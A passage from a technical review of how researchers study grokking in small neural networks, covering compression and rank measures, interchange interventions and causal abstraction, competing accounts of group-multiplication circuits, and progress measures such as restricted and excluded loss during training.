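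A file size is also only an upper limit on the ideal measure, Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces the network. No algorithm can compute that length. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) describes the practical methods as different description lengths over the same weights and identifies a conceptual gap between them and the ideal. None of DeMoss and colleagues' files was short enough to give a bound below 1, which they attribute to a small dataset and networks far larger than the task needs. Their measure shows which of two networks is more compressible, but the theorem does not yet guarantee the accuracy of either. *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) also found that several proxies for complexity fell together, but it presents the role of compression in transformers as a hypothesis.

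In an incremental (or prequential) code, the sender doesn't need to send the weights, because the receiver runs the same training procedure. The sender transmits one label at a time, encoded using the predictions of a network trained on the labels already sent, so a label to which the network gives high probability takes almost no bits. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) found that such codes compressed data very well. Variational codes, which encode the weights to limited precision, did poorly even though their training directly minimises message length.

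The incremental code is longer for a network that learns late. If a network needs 2,000 labels of the addition table before it can predict any others, those labels take about 13,200 bits to encode, however simple its final rule is. The code's regret is the number of bits it uses beyond what the labels would need if the trained network were already available. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that this regret is an upper limit on a description length of the weights. That length is measured relative to the weights that the training procedure tends to produce, so it may differ from the size of a compressed file.

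### Counting linear pieces and dimensions

Another approach measures how nonlinear the network's function is instead of measuring the weights. A ReLU network's function is made of linear pieces, and more pieces allow a more complicated function. Liu, Zhong and Tegmark (2023), in *Grokking as Compression*, extended the count of pieces to networks with smooth units and called the result the linear mapping number.

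1. Take two inputs and move from one to the other in a straight line, recording the outputs at 21 evenly spaced points.

2. Measure how well a straight line fits each output along the way, using the squared correlation, and average over the outputs. The score is 1 if the network is linear between the two inputs and lower if it bends.

3. Put the scores for all pairs of inputs into a matrix, divide the absolute values of its eigenvalues by their sum, and take the entropy S of the result in bits. The linear mapping number is 2^S.

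Suppose six inputs form three pairs, with a score of 1 within each pair and 0 between pairs. The matrix has three eigenvalues of 2 and three of 0. Each nonzero eigenvalue is 1/3 of the total, so the number is 3. For a purely linear network, the number is always 1, whatever the size of its weights.

The result depends on the layer where the measurement starts. For addition modulo 31, the measure decreased during the period between memorisation and generalisation when taken from the first hidden layer to the output. When taken from the embedding (the layer that turns each symbol into a list of values) or from the second hidden layer, it levelled off soon after memorisation. The measure can also be low without any learning, because an untrained network is close to linear.

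The linear mapping number can also rise in a network that already generalises. Liu and colleagues trained a network to compare two five-digit binary numbers digit by digit and report where they differ. After the network generalised, its linear mapping number rose before falling again, with turning points at 15 and 20. They suggest that the network switched between treating the digit pairs (0,1) and (1,0) as one case and treating them as two. That would give three or four cases for each of the five digits, or 15 or 20 in total. They did not check this explanation against the network's mechanism.

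Intrinsic dimension measures how simple the activations themselves are. It is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the curve or surface where the activations lie. Suppose a layer represents the sum s by its cosine and sine at four frequencies. As s runs from 0 to 96, the activations follow a single closed curve, so their intrinsic dimension is 1, but the curve spans eight linear directions. Counting directions therefore overstates how many quantities the layer represents. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, 17 of the 512 possible directions in the middle layer's activations were enough to keep 99% of the held-out accuracy.

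### How a growing margin can look like compression

Mehendale and Chopra designed their study partly to find out when such counts mislead. They trained two kinds of network on the addition table modulo 97. One was the multilayer perceptron (a network without attention) described earlier, which has 128 squaring units. They trained it for 100,000 steps from 15 random starts, with five copies trained on shuffled answers as negative controls. They repeated the experiment on multiplication modulo 97 and addition modulo 113.

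The other was the one-layer transformer whose 30 runs were described earlier. The researchers ran the last 15 only after deciding how to measure when compression happened. As negative controls, they used seven transformers that fitted their training cases but never generalised. One was the only run of the 30 that failed to generalise, and the other six had weaker weight decay.

To count directions, they cut one weight matrix at a time down to its strongest singular directions. They recorded the fewest directions that leave the network's outputs nearly unchanged (the output direction count) and the fewest that keep 99% of its held-out accuracy.

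The two counts can differ because accuracy depends only on which output is largest. Suppose the right answer has an output of 0.55 and the best wrong answer has 0.50. If deleting a direction lowers the first by 0.04 and raises the second by 0.04, the network gets the answer wrong. If further training raises the right answer's output to 0.97, the same deletion no longer changes the prediction. As the margin (the right answer's lead over the best wrong answer) grows, more directions can be deleted without reducing accuracy, although deleting them changes the outputs as much as before.

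This happened in the multilayer perceptron. Its output direction count shows no simplification, but its first-layer matrix appears much simpler by step 20,000, when it needed only 65 directions to keep the accuracy, down from about 110 around the generalisation onset.

| Training step | Held-out accuracy | Median margin | Directions that keep accuracy | Directions that keep outputs | Effective rank |
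|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11,000 | 67% | 0.025 | 119 | 122 | 115.8 |
| 20,000 | 100% | 0.470 | 65 | 122 | 114.4 |
| 100,000 | 100% | 0.611 | 89 | 127 | 104.0 |

Between the last two rows, the matrix becomes simpler by effective rank but more complicated by both direction counts. Its 65 strongest directions grew by about half, while the other 63 hardly changed. This made the singular values less equal, which lowered the effective rank. But the units square their input, so deleting the weak directions has a larger effect as the strong ones grow. If t is the part of the input from the strong directions and r the part from the weak ones, deleting r changes the result by 2tr + r².

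Directions that can be removed without loss of accuracy still affect the network's answers. At the end of training, Mehendale and Chopra added noise to the inputs of the squaring units. When the noise was confined to the directions needed for accuracy, 92% of answers were correct, compared with only 71% when the same amount of noise was confined to the remaining directions.

The count also varies with the training procedure. With cross-entropy, an error measure that rewards a high probability for the right answer, the perceptron's output direction count ended at 70. Raising the weight decay from 0.01 to 0.03 and 0.1 gave counts of 100 and 118, and the networks generalised at all three settings. At 0.3, the first-layer matrix collapsed to an effective rank of 1, making this network the simplest in the series by that measure, but its accuracy stayed at chance.

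### The transformer's few directions

In the transformers, by contrast, the embedding, the readout and the two matrices of the middle layer each had an output direction count between 8 and 13 after generalisation. A growing margin cannot explain this, since the count is based on the outputs. The counts are also consistent with the trigonometric algorithm. About four frequencies held 90% of the embedding's power, and each frequency needs a cosine and a sine, which makes about eight directions.

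The negative controls stayed two to nine times wider than the networks that generalised. Their readouts needed between 53 and 83 directions at the end of training, compared with about 9. The choice of directions matters as well as their number. Restricting the middle layer's input matrix to 13 random directions left accuracy at about 12%.

Without such controls, another matrix, the one that forms the attention heads' queries, would have been misleading. A query determines which symbols a head draws information from. The matrix had only four directions in the generalising transformers, but it also had four in all seven that never generalised. The low rank comes from the design of the network, which gives its answer at the equals sign. That sign is the same in every problem, so each of the four heads only ever uses one query.

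Even the transformer's narrow matrices take too many bits for the code-length bound to be informative. The middle layer's input matrix has 128 rows and 512 columns, so storing 13 directions takes 13 × (128 + 512) = 8,320 numbers. At one bit per number, this matrix alone would take about twice the bound's limit of 4,070 bits.

### Networks that generalise but cannot be truncated

*Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (Xu, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Xu trained transformers to compute x + y, xy and x² + y² modulo 97 at once, using half of the (x, y) pairs for training. The three tasks shared a trunk of two or four layers, and each had its own linear readout. Models with all 15 combinations of three sizes and five weight decays generalised, with mean held-out accuracies above 97%.

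Xu then subtracted each trunk matrix's starting values from its final values, kept the 64 strongest singular directions of this change, and added the result back to the starting values. Xu left the heads and the embedding at their final weights. The accuracies below are averages over the three tasks.

| Network | Weight decay 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, width 128 | 67% | 61% | 22% | 21% | 4% |
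| 4 layers, width 128 | 87% | 66% | 38% | 29% | 3% |
| 4 layers, width 256 | 74% | 75% | 70% | 19% | 8% |

The paper's introduction gives a mean of about 1% for this test, which its results contradict. Truncation does serious damage in most settings, though how much depends strongly on weight decay. But when Xu truncated the heads to 64 directions and left the trunk intact, every network kept more than 99% accuracy.

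Effective rank would not have shown the influence of weight decay, because it is calculated from the entropy of the singular values, which was nearly the same at every setting. Xu concludes that stronger weight decay makes a network rely more on its weaker directions.

*The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (Xu, 2026) reports still greater fragility in two-layer networks trained on addition and multiplication. Keeping only 64 of the 128 directions of each weight matrix's change left accuracy at chance. Keeping only the larger half of the individual weight changes had the same effect, although they made up 99.3% of the total squared change. Even multiplying the whole change by 0.95 or 1.05 reduced accuracy to chance.

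One way of compressing the three-task networks did work. Xu treated each checkpoint as one long list of weights and found the main directions along which the list moved during training. Two to six of these directions were enough to recover 95% of the original accuracy. The description is still long, because each direction is itself a list as long as the network, with 315,427 numbers for the smallest network. Any trained network lies on the straight line from its starting weights to its final weights, so a single well-chosen direction would recover it perfectly. The directions also come from training on the data, so a code that uses them is not fixed in advance.

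### Whether the two results conflict

A transformer that needs 8 to 13 directions per matrix seems hard to reconcile with one that fails with 64. The number of tasks probably doesn't explain the difference, because three tasks that each needed 13 separate directions would need only 39 in total. But Mehendale and Chopra truncated one matrix at a time, while Xu truncated every trunk matrix together, so errors from one layer passed into the next. Xu's trunks are also deeper.

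More importantly, Mehendale and Chopra truncated the final matrix, while Xu truncated the change from the starting matrix. Weight decay removes nearly all of the random starting values. In Xu's smallest network, it would shrink them to less than a millionth of their original size by the time the network generalised, at either the weakest or the strongest setting. The change is therefore the final matrix minus random values that the final matrix barely contains. If the final matrix has rank 8, truncating it to eight directions loses nothing, but a change truncated to 64 directions no longer cancels all of the random values, so some of them stay in the network.

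The singular values fit this explanation. In a large square matrix of random numbers, about 51% of the directions carry 90% of the total squared size, and about 77% carry 99%. These figures are somewhat higher for non-square matrices, which Xu's trunks also contain. In Xu's changes, 44–52% of the directions carried 90%, and 77–80% carried 99%. Leftover noise could also explain the trend in the table, because stronger weight decay tends to leave smaller final weights, which the same noise would disturb more.

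Some evidence supports Xu's own reading. Mehendale and Chopra counted directions in the final matrix, and their perceptron also used more of them under stronger weight decay. Leftover noise also poorly explains the failure at 0.95, where the network keeps 95% of its final weights and regains only 5% of its starting ones. Truncating the final matrices of Xu's networks, first one at a time and then together, would show how much of the difference comes from the method.

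## What intervening on internal states shows

Researchers learn what the parts of a network do by reading its internal states or, better, by changing them and observing the effect on the output. Measures of compression describe only how much of the network is in use.

### From reading a state to swapping it

Probing supports the weakest claim. A probe is a small model trained to read a variable from a network's activations, and a linear probe does this with a weighted sum. If a probe recovers a + b from a layer, this shows only that the layer contains information about the sum. A linear probe can also recover the sum from the hand-filled addition table, which never adds anything, because a probe trained on all the pairs only has to give each pair's unit the right weight. The information a probe finds may also have no effect on the network's output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*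 (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) describes a small network where this is true by construction.

Ablation removes or overwrites a component to see what the network loses. *Irreducible representations versus cosets*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes doing this to a transformer trained on addition modulo 113. Deleting any one of three frequencies from the embedding raised the test loss by between 9.0 and 17.4, where guessing evenly among the 113 answers gives a loss of 4.7. Deleting any of the other 53 frequencies raised it by at most 0.047, and with only the three important ones left, the network still got 97.4% of test cases right. The network needs these three frequencies, but ablation doesn't show what it needs them for. A component that every computation in the network depends on would look just as necessary.

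Activation patching replaces a component's activation on one input with its activation on another. Suppose a network counts two objects in one image and one in another. If copying an activation from the first run into the second changes the answer from 1 to 2, the activation carries information that differs between the images, though not necessarily the count.

An interchange intervention makes the same kind of copy but starts from a hypothesised rule with a named internal variable. The researcher uses the rule to predict which answer the network should give after each swap. A correct prediction is stronger evidence than a changed answer, because a swap can change the answer for many reasons but will rarely produce the predicted answer by accident. Many papers use the names of the two methods interchangeably.

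### One swap on the addition table

A network that adds modulo 7 answers 1 on both (3, 5) and (2, 6), since both sums are 8. An experimenter then runs it on (3, 5) again, the base input, but overwrites the state thought to hold the first operand with its value from the run on (2, 6), the source input. If the state does hold the first operand, the network is now adding 2 and 5 and should answer 0. In the trigonometric algorithm, the first angle changes from 3/7 to 2/7 of a turn, and 2/7 + 5/7 is a full turn, which is the position of 0. Neither original run gave 0, so the network can't have copied the answer from either.

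| What the swapped state holds | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| The first operand | 2 + 5 = 0 |
| The second operand | 3 + 6 = 2 |
| The sum | 1 |
| Nothing that the network uses | 1 |

Because these two inputs have the same sum, swapping states between them can't show whether a state holds the sum or is ignored by the network. If the source is (2, 4), which has a different sum, swapping the state that holds the sum changes the output to 6, while swapping an unused state leaves it at 1. A researcher repeats the swap over many combinations of base and source. The interchange accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the rule's prediction.

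Some swap tests are too easy to pass. Overwriting the embedding of the first symbol has the same effect as typing in a different symbol, so any accurate network will pass. Copying a whole layer is also too easy a test, because everything after that layer then runs as it did on the source input and gives the source's answer. The hand-filled table passes both tests. With two operands, the only quantity the rule computes from the inputs is the sum, which is already the answer, so perfect interchange accuracy on the sum is little evidence of how the network adds. The test is more demanding when the rule includes an intermediate quantity that the network still has to combine with something else.

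### Causal abstraction

Geiger and colleagues explain their method using the example of a network that receives three whole numbers x, y and z, each from 0 to 9, and outputs their sum.

1. State a hypothesis as a small causal model, a set of variables with a rule for computing each from earlier ones. Here the model first computes S = x + y and then outputs S + z.

2. Choose an alignment, which pairs each variable in the model with a place in the network. S might correspond to some set of units in the second layer.

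3. Make the same swap in both. With base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 5, 6), setting S to its source value of 9 makes the model output 9 + 3 = 12. The network should also output 12 after the researcher copies the aligned units from the source run.

If the two agree for every base and source, and the corresponding swaps for z agree too, the model is a causal abstraction of the network. With 1,000 possible inputs, there are a million combinations of base and source for each variable. The general condition is

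τ(L with I set to i, run on x) = H with τ(I set to i), run on τ(x),

where L is the network, H is the causal model, and τ translates the network's states and interventions into those of the model. In other words, intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same outcome as translating first and then intervening on the model. Trained networks rarely satisfy this exactly, so researchers report the interchange accuracy as a measure of how close they come.

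The method also gives informative negative results. Geiger and colleagues trained two networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One was based on the language model BERT and got 88% of test cases right. The swaps revealed part of the hypothesised structure in that network. They revealed no such structure in the other, a recurrent network that scored 46%.

### Searching for the alignment

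A variable need not occupy its own units. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network that outputs "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. Its two hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂.

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8, which happens only for (1, 1), where the sum is 1.88. Suppose a researcher thinks that h₁ holds the first input, x₁. Copying h₁ from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1) should then make the network output "true". But the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so it outputs "false". If the researcher first rotates the state back by 20 degrees, the two coordinates are exactly x₁ and x₂, and every swap works, so the researcher was right about the algorithm but had looked for its variables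 in the wrong place.

Distributed alignment search finds such a rotation automatically.

1. Choose a causal model, a layer, and the number of coordinates to allot to each variable.

2. Start with a random rotation of the layer's activations.

3. Run a base and a source input, rotate both states, copy the coordinates allotted to the variable from the source to the base, rotate back, and let the network finish.

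4. Compare its output with the model's prediction and adjust the rotation by gradient descent to reduce the error. The network's own weights stay fixed.

5. After many rounds, measure the interchange accuracy, preferably on inputs that the search did not use.

### Components of an algebra

In *From Groups to Rings*, Zheng, Li and colleagues measured interchange accuracy in transformers that had grokked 11 commutative algebras, small number systems whose elements can be added and multiplied. Some of these algebras split into independent components. One example is the set of expressions u + vx, where u and v are whole numbers modulo 5 and x² = 1. Each expression corresponds to the pair (u + v, u − v), and multiplying two expressions multiplies their pairs entry by entry. The pairs for 1 + 2x and 3 + x are (3, 4) and (4, 2). Their product is (2, 3), which corresponds to 2x, the same answer as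 multiplying the expressions directly. A network could therefore handle the two entries separately. If it does, swapping the state for one entry should change that entry of the answer and leave the other unchanged.

Interchange accuracy was at least 0.97 for all the grokked models. This includes the models for the six algebras, out of eleven, that don't split completely because they contain nonzero elements with a power equal to zero. When a model gave a wrong answer, the error stayed within a component 3.8 times as often as chance would predict. A network's accuracy alone can explain why it passes some swaps, but it doesn't explain this pattern in the errors.

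Zheng and colleagues also found that the alignment emerged together with grokking. This is partly to be expected, because a successful swap often gives the network a combination of entries it never saw in training. A network that can't yet answer unseen cases will usually get such a combination wrong, however it organises its states. For non-commutative groups, where the order of the operands matters, the alignment was selective, and models needed more capacity to learn the task.

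### When reading and using come apart

A variable can be easy to read from an internal state that the network does not use. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, tested this on the language model Llama-2-7B, using prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19". They looked for the direction in the model's activations that carries the person's year of birth. To test a direction, they replaced one person's value along it with the value for someone born in another decade, then measured the squared error between the model's predicted decade and the second person's decade of birth.

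| How they chose the direction | Error after the swap | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least-squares probe | 13.7 | 3.7 decades |
| Probe with a penalty on large weights | 7.1 | 2.7 decades |
| Distributed alignment search | 6.4 | 2.5 decades |

The ordinary probe read the birth year best on the data used to fit it, but swapping along its direction gave an error of 13.7, the same as doing nothing. The other two directions carry some of the information the model uses, though a typical miss of two and a half decades is far from full control.

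The failure comes from the way a probe weighs directions. After a change of coordinates that makes the directions uncorrelated, the weight on each one is

covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n),

where n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose one direction has variance 2 and covariance 1 with the target, while another hardly varies and has variance 0.00001 and covariance 0.001. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.5 and 100, so the probe points almost entirely along the second. If λ/n is 0.01, the second weight falls to 0.1 and the first hardly changes.

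Testing the probe on new data does not always expose the problem. It did in Llama, where the ordinary probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38 on held-out names. But another test used a small transformer that predicts the output of a random process with three hidden states. On held-out sequences, the ordinary probe still read the variable about ten times more accurately than the penalised probe, even though changing the network's internal state along the ordinary probe's directions had almost no effect.

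An internal state can also affect a network's answer when probes read that answer from it poorly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) studies a vision transformer that counts objects in images. The network cuts each image into patches and collects its answer in an extra position called the CLS token. In the middle layers, linear probes recovered the total count poorly from patches that contained an object. Yet copying the activations of such a patch from a two-object image onto the same object in a one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2. In the last layers, probes read the count from these patches with more than 90% accuracy, but copying them did not change the answer. Probes on the CLS token passed 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but the token affected the answer only in the last layers.

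The two mismatches differ in strength. A patch that changes the answer must differ between the images in a way that affects the answer, so a weak linear probe may have missed information in another form. The middle patches also seem to carry less than a full count. When Huang and Chang copied a patch from a three-object image into a one-object image, the answer rose to 2 but never to 3.

### Maps that can fit any algorithm

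Causal abstraction depends on how the network is mapped to the causal model. If any mapping is allowed, almost any network implements almost any algorithm. Philosophers raised the same problem about physical systems in general, as Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) recount in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. If physical states can be mapped to computational states in any way at all, saying that a brain or a machine runs a particular program tells us almost nothing.

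A table for adding three numbers modulo 97 can get an interchange accuracy of 100% for an algorithm it does not run. The table has one unit for every triple (x, y, z) and never forms a partial sum. But we can relabel the state for each triple as (x + y, x, z). Replacing the first entry with the partial sum s from a source input then produces the state for the triple (x, s − x, z), for which the table outputs s + z. The algorithm "first add x and y, then add z" predicts the same output, so every interchange counts as a success.

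The relabelling can make even an untrained network pass the swap test while it still gets ordinary inputs wrong. Suppose the network's state is different for every triple and its readout can produce every answer from some state. The relabelling gives each state two labels, the triple and its partial sum x + y. Replacing the base's partial sum with the source's makes the two labels disagree whenever the sums differ, which is about 96 times in 97. No input produces such a combination, so the map can assign it to any unused state, including one from which the readout gives the predicted answer, and the network passes.

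In both cases the map does the arithmetic. The usual remedy is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations. No rotation of the three-number table can pass every swap. Because the table's readout is linear, each answer's score after a swap is a contribution from the base plus a contribution from the source. Summed over every combination of z and s, the scores for the answers s + z equal the scores for the answers s + z + 1, so the right answers cannot always score highest.

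If the map is restricted to rotations, low interchange accuracy shows only that the search failed, because a network may store a variable in a form that no rotation can isolate. Geiger and colleagues argue that the question of which maps to allow is best studied together with generalisation and prediction. A map that lists the relabelling case by case does not cover inputs outside the list, so it would fail a test on new inputs.

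A researcher can also run the same procedure where it should fail, on an untrained network or with scrambled labels. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) gave language models multiple-choice questions with a sentence that attributed a wrong option to an expert, then asked them to explain their answers. In the strongest case, a direction predicted which option the sentence had named, with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be perfect), and intervening on it affected the explanation more than intervening on a comparable random direction. But a direction fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61–76% of the effect, so most of the effect did not depend on the information the direction was supposed to carry. The comparison with a random direction alone would not have revealed this.

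### Dormant pathways and unnatural states

Even a simple map can produce a misleading swap. Suppose a layer has two units. The first is +1 or −1 depending on some variable, but nothing later in the network uses it. The second is 0 on every real input, but changing it would change the output. A researcher takes a base state of (−1, 0) and a source state of (1, 0), and swaps only the component along the diagonal between the two units. Copying the source's value moves the base state to (0, 1). The output then changes as if the network used the variable, but it changes only because the swap altered the second unit. Emneby and colleagues cite a warning by Makelov and colleagues about interventions that activate pathways the network never uses.

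One reply is that directions in real networks often have a part that does not affect later layers, so finding such a part does not prove that a result is an illusion. To check, the researcher can repeat the swap with only the part that does affect later layers. If the network really uses the direction, the swap will still have an effect. In the example it has none, because the second unit is 0 in both runs.

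The wider objection is that an intervention may put the network into a state that no input produces, and its response there may not reflect how it normally works. Setting a unit to zero does this if the unit is never near zero. Interchange interventions reduce the risk because they copy values that occur on real inputs. Emneby and colleagues rely on this safeguard in the birth-year experiment, but the two-unit example shows that it is incomplete, since a real value along one direction can still combine with the rest of the state to make a state that no input produces. Their better evidence is that two different methods agree. They fitted the penalised probe to read the year and used swaps only to set the penalty. It lies 26 degrees from the direction that alignment search found, while the ordinary probe lies 85 degrees from it. On a small table, a researcher can check directly whether the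 state after a swap is close to one that some input produces.

### Rival explanations and spare components

A network can pass the test for two different algorithms at once, even if the test allows only rotations. Suppose a network stores x, y and z in three units and adds them in the readout. Let the base input be (1, 2, 3) and the source input be (4, 5, 7). Swapping in the source's value along the direction that weights the first two units equally changes the state to (4, 5, 3) and the output to 12, as "(x + y) + z" predicts. Doing the same for the last two units gives (1, 5.5, 6.5) and an output of 13, as "x + (y + z)" predicts. Both hypotheses have perfect interchange accuracy, although the network computes neither partial sum.

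More swaps can resolve this. The network also passes when the researcher swaps x, y or z alone, so both results can be explained by the network storing the three numbers separately. Geiger and colleagues ran a similar check on a language model that judged whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". Alignment search gave a variable for the entailment relation an interchange accuracy of 100%. But they could split the aligned state into separate representations of the two words, so the model was storing the words there, not the relation between them. In a task about whether objects were equal, the variables did not split this way.

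Redundancy creates the opposite problem, in which a component has the role the hypothesis gives it but fails the test. If two components carry the same variable, removing one may change nothing because the other still carries it, and swapping one leaves the network with two conflicting values. Researchers therefore need to remove or swap components in groups, as in the parity networks described earlier. They can also keep a proposed circuit and delete everything else, which tests whether the circuit is sufficient even when no single part of it is necessary.

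### Two accounts of group multiplication

These tests can leave a lot of room for disagreement, as a dispute over a slightly harder table shows. There are 120 ways to reorder five objects, and doing one reordering after another always gives another of the 120. The multiplication table for these reorderings has 14,400 entries, and unlike in addition, the order of the two operands matters. The reorderings form a group under this operation, as the whole numbers modulo 97 do under addition.

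Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks with one hidden layer use matrices to fill in the table. A representation of a group assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying matrices matches combining elements. The embeddings supply the matrices for a and b, the hidden units multiply them, and the readout compares the product with each candidate c using the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, which is largest when c is correct. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, so the trigonometric algorithm is a special case.

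In the main network, the traces of two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the 120 output scores. Replacing the scores with this approximation cut the test loss by 70%. The embeddings used 17 of 120 possible directions, as many as the two representations need.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) studied the same type of network and reached a different conclusion. In their account, a unit checks something much simpler, such as whether the combined reordering moves the object in place 1 to place 5. This happens if the place where the first reordering puts the object matches the place from which the second reordering fills place 5. Each reordering adds a value to the unit, such as 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, that depends on its place in this comparison, and the two values cancel when the places match. Twenty-five such checks, one for each pair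 of start and end places, identify the combined reordering. The reorderings that pass one check form a coset, which is a shifted copy of a smaller group inside the full group.

Researchers tested the coset account by intervening on 128 trained networks. In 126 of them, removing the units that did not fit the coset pattern left accuracy unchanged. Other interventions changed how the remaining parts worked.

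| Change to the network | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.99% |
| Exchange the two operands' embeddings | 1% |
| Reverse the sign of one operand's contribution | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both | 100% |
| Replace the ReLU with the absolute value | 100% |

The failure after exchanging the embeddings is weak evidence, because a network that learned separate embeddings for its two operands could be expected to fail whatever its algorithm. The last row, where the absolute value replaces the ReLU, is stronger evidence. In the coset account, only the difference between zero and nonzero matters. A ReLU loses half of the nonzero cases by turning negative values into zero, but the absolute value keeps them, so the network should improve. Its average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, an improvement that Stander and colleagues say the matrix account does not predict.

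They also proved that a network that counts shared cosets will produce scores that correlate with the traces, so much of the evidence for matrix multiplication fits both accounts. They found no sign that the hidden units multiply matrices, apart from a simple representation that records whether a reordering is even or odd.

*Irreducible representations versus cosets* attempts a sharper test by training transformers on two groups of 104 elements that have identical traces but different subgroups. Probes read some cosets perfectly, but a control that used only the representations active in the network did at least as well on average. The probes therefore found nothing that the representations didn't already supply, and their success doesn't favour the coset account. An ablation didn't settle the question either, because the coset directions overlapped with the representations and removing one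 damaged the other. The probes covered only normal subgroups, whose left and right cosets coincide, while the circuits that Stander and colleagues describe mostly use subgroups that are not normal, so the result does little to rule those circuits out.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure that both accounts had missed. The network learns a small set of vectors that the representation's matrices only rearrange. In one representation of the five-object group, these are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and each reordering permutes them just as it permutes the objects. A coset is defined by which vector goes where, and the matrices that move the vectors are the representation, so each earlier account had described part of the same circuit.

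Wu and colleagues tested this explanation by turning it into a proof of the network's accuracy. A program builds an idealised network from the explanation and calculates the right answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer for each input. It then bounds how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. If the lead is greater than the possible difference, the real network must be right on that input. Running every input would give the exact accuracy without any explanation, so the proof is useful only if it is faster. This one took a third of the time. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks trained on the five-object group, while they could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier accounts alone. For the remaining 55%, either the explanation leaves something out or the bounds are too loose.

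## What the course of training shows

Swaps and ablations on a finished network show what its parts do, but not how they came to do it. Researchers who save checkpoints during training can also see the order in which properties changed, how fast each one changed, and whether two properties found together in the finished network ever occurred separately. But checkpoints 250 steps apart can't reveal the order of two changes that happen between them, and the order of slower changes can depend on the threshold the researcher sets for each.

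### Restricted and excluded loss

A progress measure is a quantity that researchers compute at each checkpoint to track a mechanism before it shows in the network's answers. Nanda and colleagues built two such measures from their analysis of the finished network. Their main network adds modulo 113 and ends up using the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which they call its key frequencies.

1. Run a checkpoint on all 12,769 pairs (a, b). For each candidate answer c, the network's scores fill a grid of 113 rows and 113 columns.

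2. Rewrite each grid as a sum of waves in a and b, using a two-dimensional Fourier transform. This loses nothing, since adding the waves back together gives the original grid.

3. For the restricted loss, keep only the constant term and the 20 terms that express cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) at the key frequencies, where w = 2πk/113. There are four terms per frequency because each one multiplies cos(wa) or sin(wa) by cos(wb) or sin(wb). Set all other terms to zero and compute the loss from the scores that remain.

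4. For the excluded loss, remove the key frequencies, keep everything else, and compute the loss on the training pairs alone.

The restricted loss is low if the trigonometric algorithm alone gives the right answers. The excluded loss is low if the network can still answer its training pairs without that algorithm, which early in training would mean it had memorised them. The method assumes that memorised answers are spread thinly over all the waves. If they resembled random noise, the 20 terms would hold about 0.16% of their total squared size, so removing those terms would hardly affect the memorised answers.

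### The three phases

With these measures, Nanda and colleagues divided the training of their main network into three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

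During circuit formation, the network's answers to the training pairs stay correct but depend less and less on memory. The training and test losses do not reveal this change, which takes 8,000 epochs. Nanda and colleagues attribute the later drop in test loss to weight decay, which removes the memorised solution once the trigonometric circuit can fit the training pairs with smaller weights. As this explanation predicts, the sum of squared weights falls during circuit formation and then more sharply during cleanup.

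The same pattern appears on other tasks and in many more runs. Chughtai and colleagues found it in networks that learn group multiplication, where the jump in test performance also came during cleanup. Their networks also grokked when trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training. In Mehendale and Chopra's 29 transformers that generalised, the restricted loss had completed half its fall about 2,000 steps before the onset of generalisation, and the excluded loss had completed half its rise about 1,000 steps before the onset.

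The phases also look less distinct in those 29 runs. Three thousand steps before the onset, held-out accuracy averaged 16%, well above the 1% expected from guessing. Much of the fall in restricted loss therefore happened while accuracy was already rising, rather than during a plateau. The studies also differ on which phase contains the rise in excluded loss. Nanda and colleagues place it in circuit formation, Chughtai and colleagues in both later phases, and Mehendale and Chopra in cleanup.

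The excluded loss is also hard to interpret as a measure of remaining memorization. Around the onset, it averaged about 16 in Mehendale and Chopra's runs, whereas guessing evenly among 97 answers gives a loss of 4.6. With the key frequencies removed, the network therefore did worse than even guessing because its outputs strongly favored wrong answers.

### How gradual progress produces a sharp curve

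Accuracy depends only on which score is highest, so it can jump while the scores change steadily. Suppose a network chooses among 113 answers, and on an unseen pair its memorised solution adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every score. The trigonometric circuit then raises the right answer's score by an amount called its lead.

| Lead of the right answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
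|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unseen pairs | 1% | 8% | 31% | 66% | 91% | 99% |

If the lead grows at a constant rate, accuracy stays near zero, climbs steeply and then levels off. Only the size of the lead relative to the noise matters, so removing memorised components has the same effect as strengthening the circuit. Claims about which change came first need a stated threshold. In this example, a measure that changes when the lead reaches 3 does so after accuracy passes 10% but before it passes 95%.

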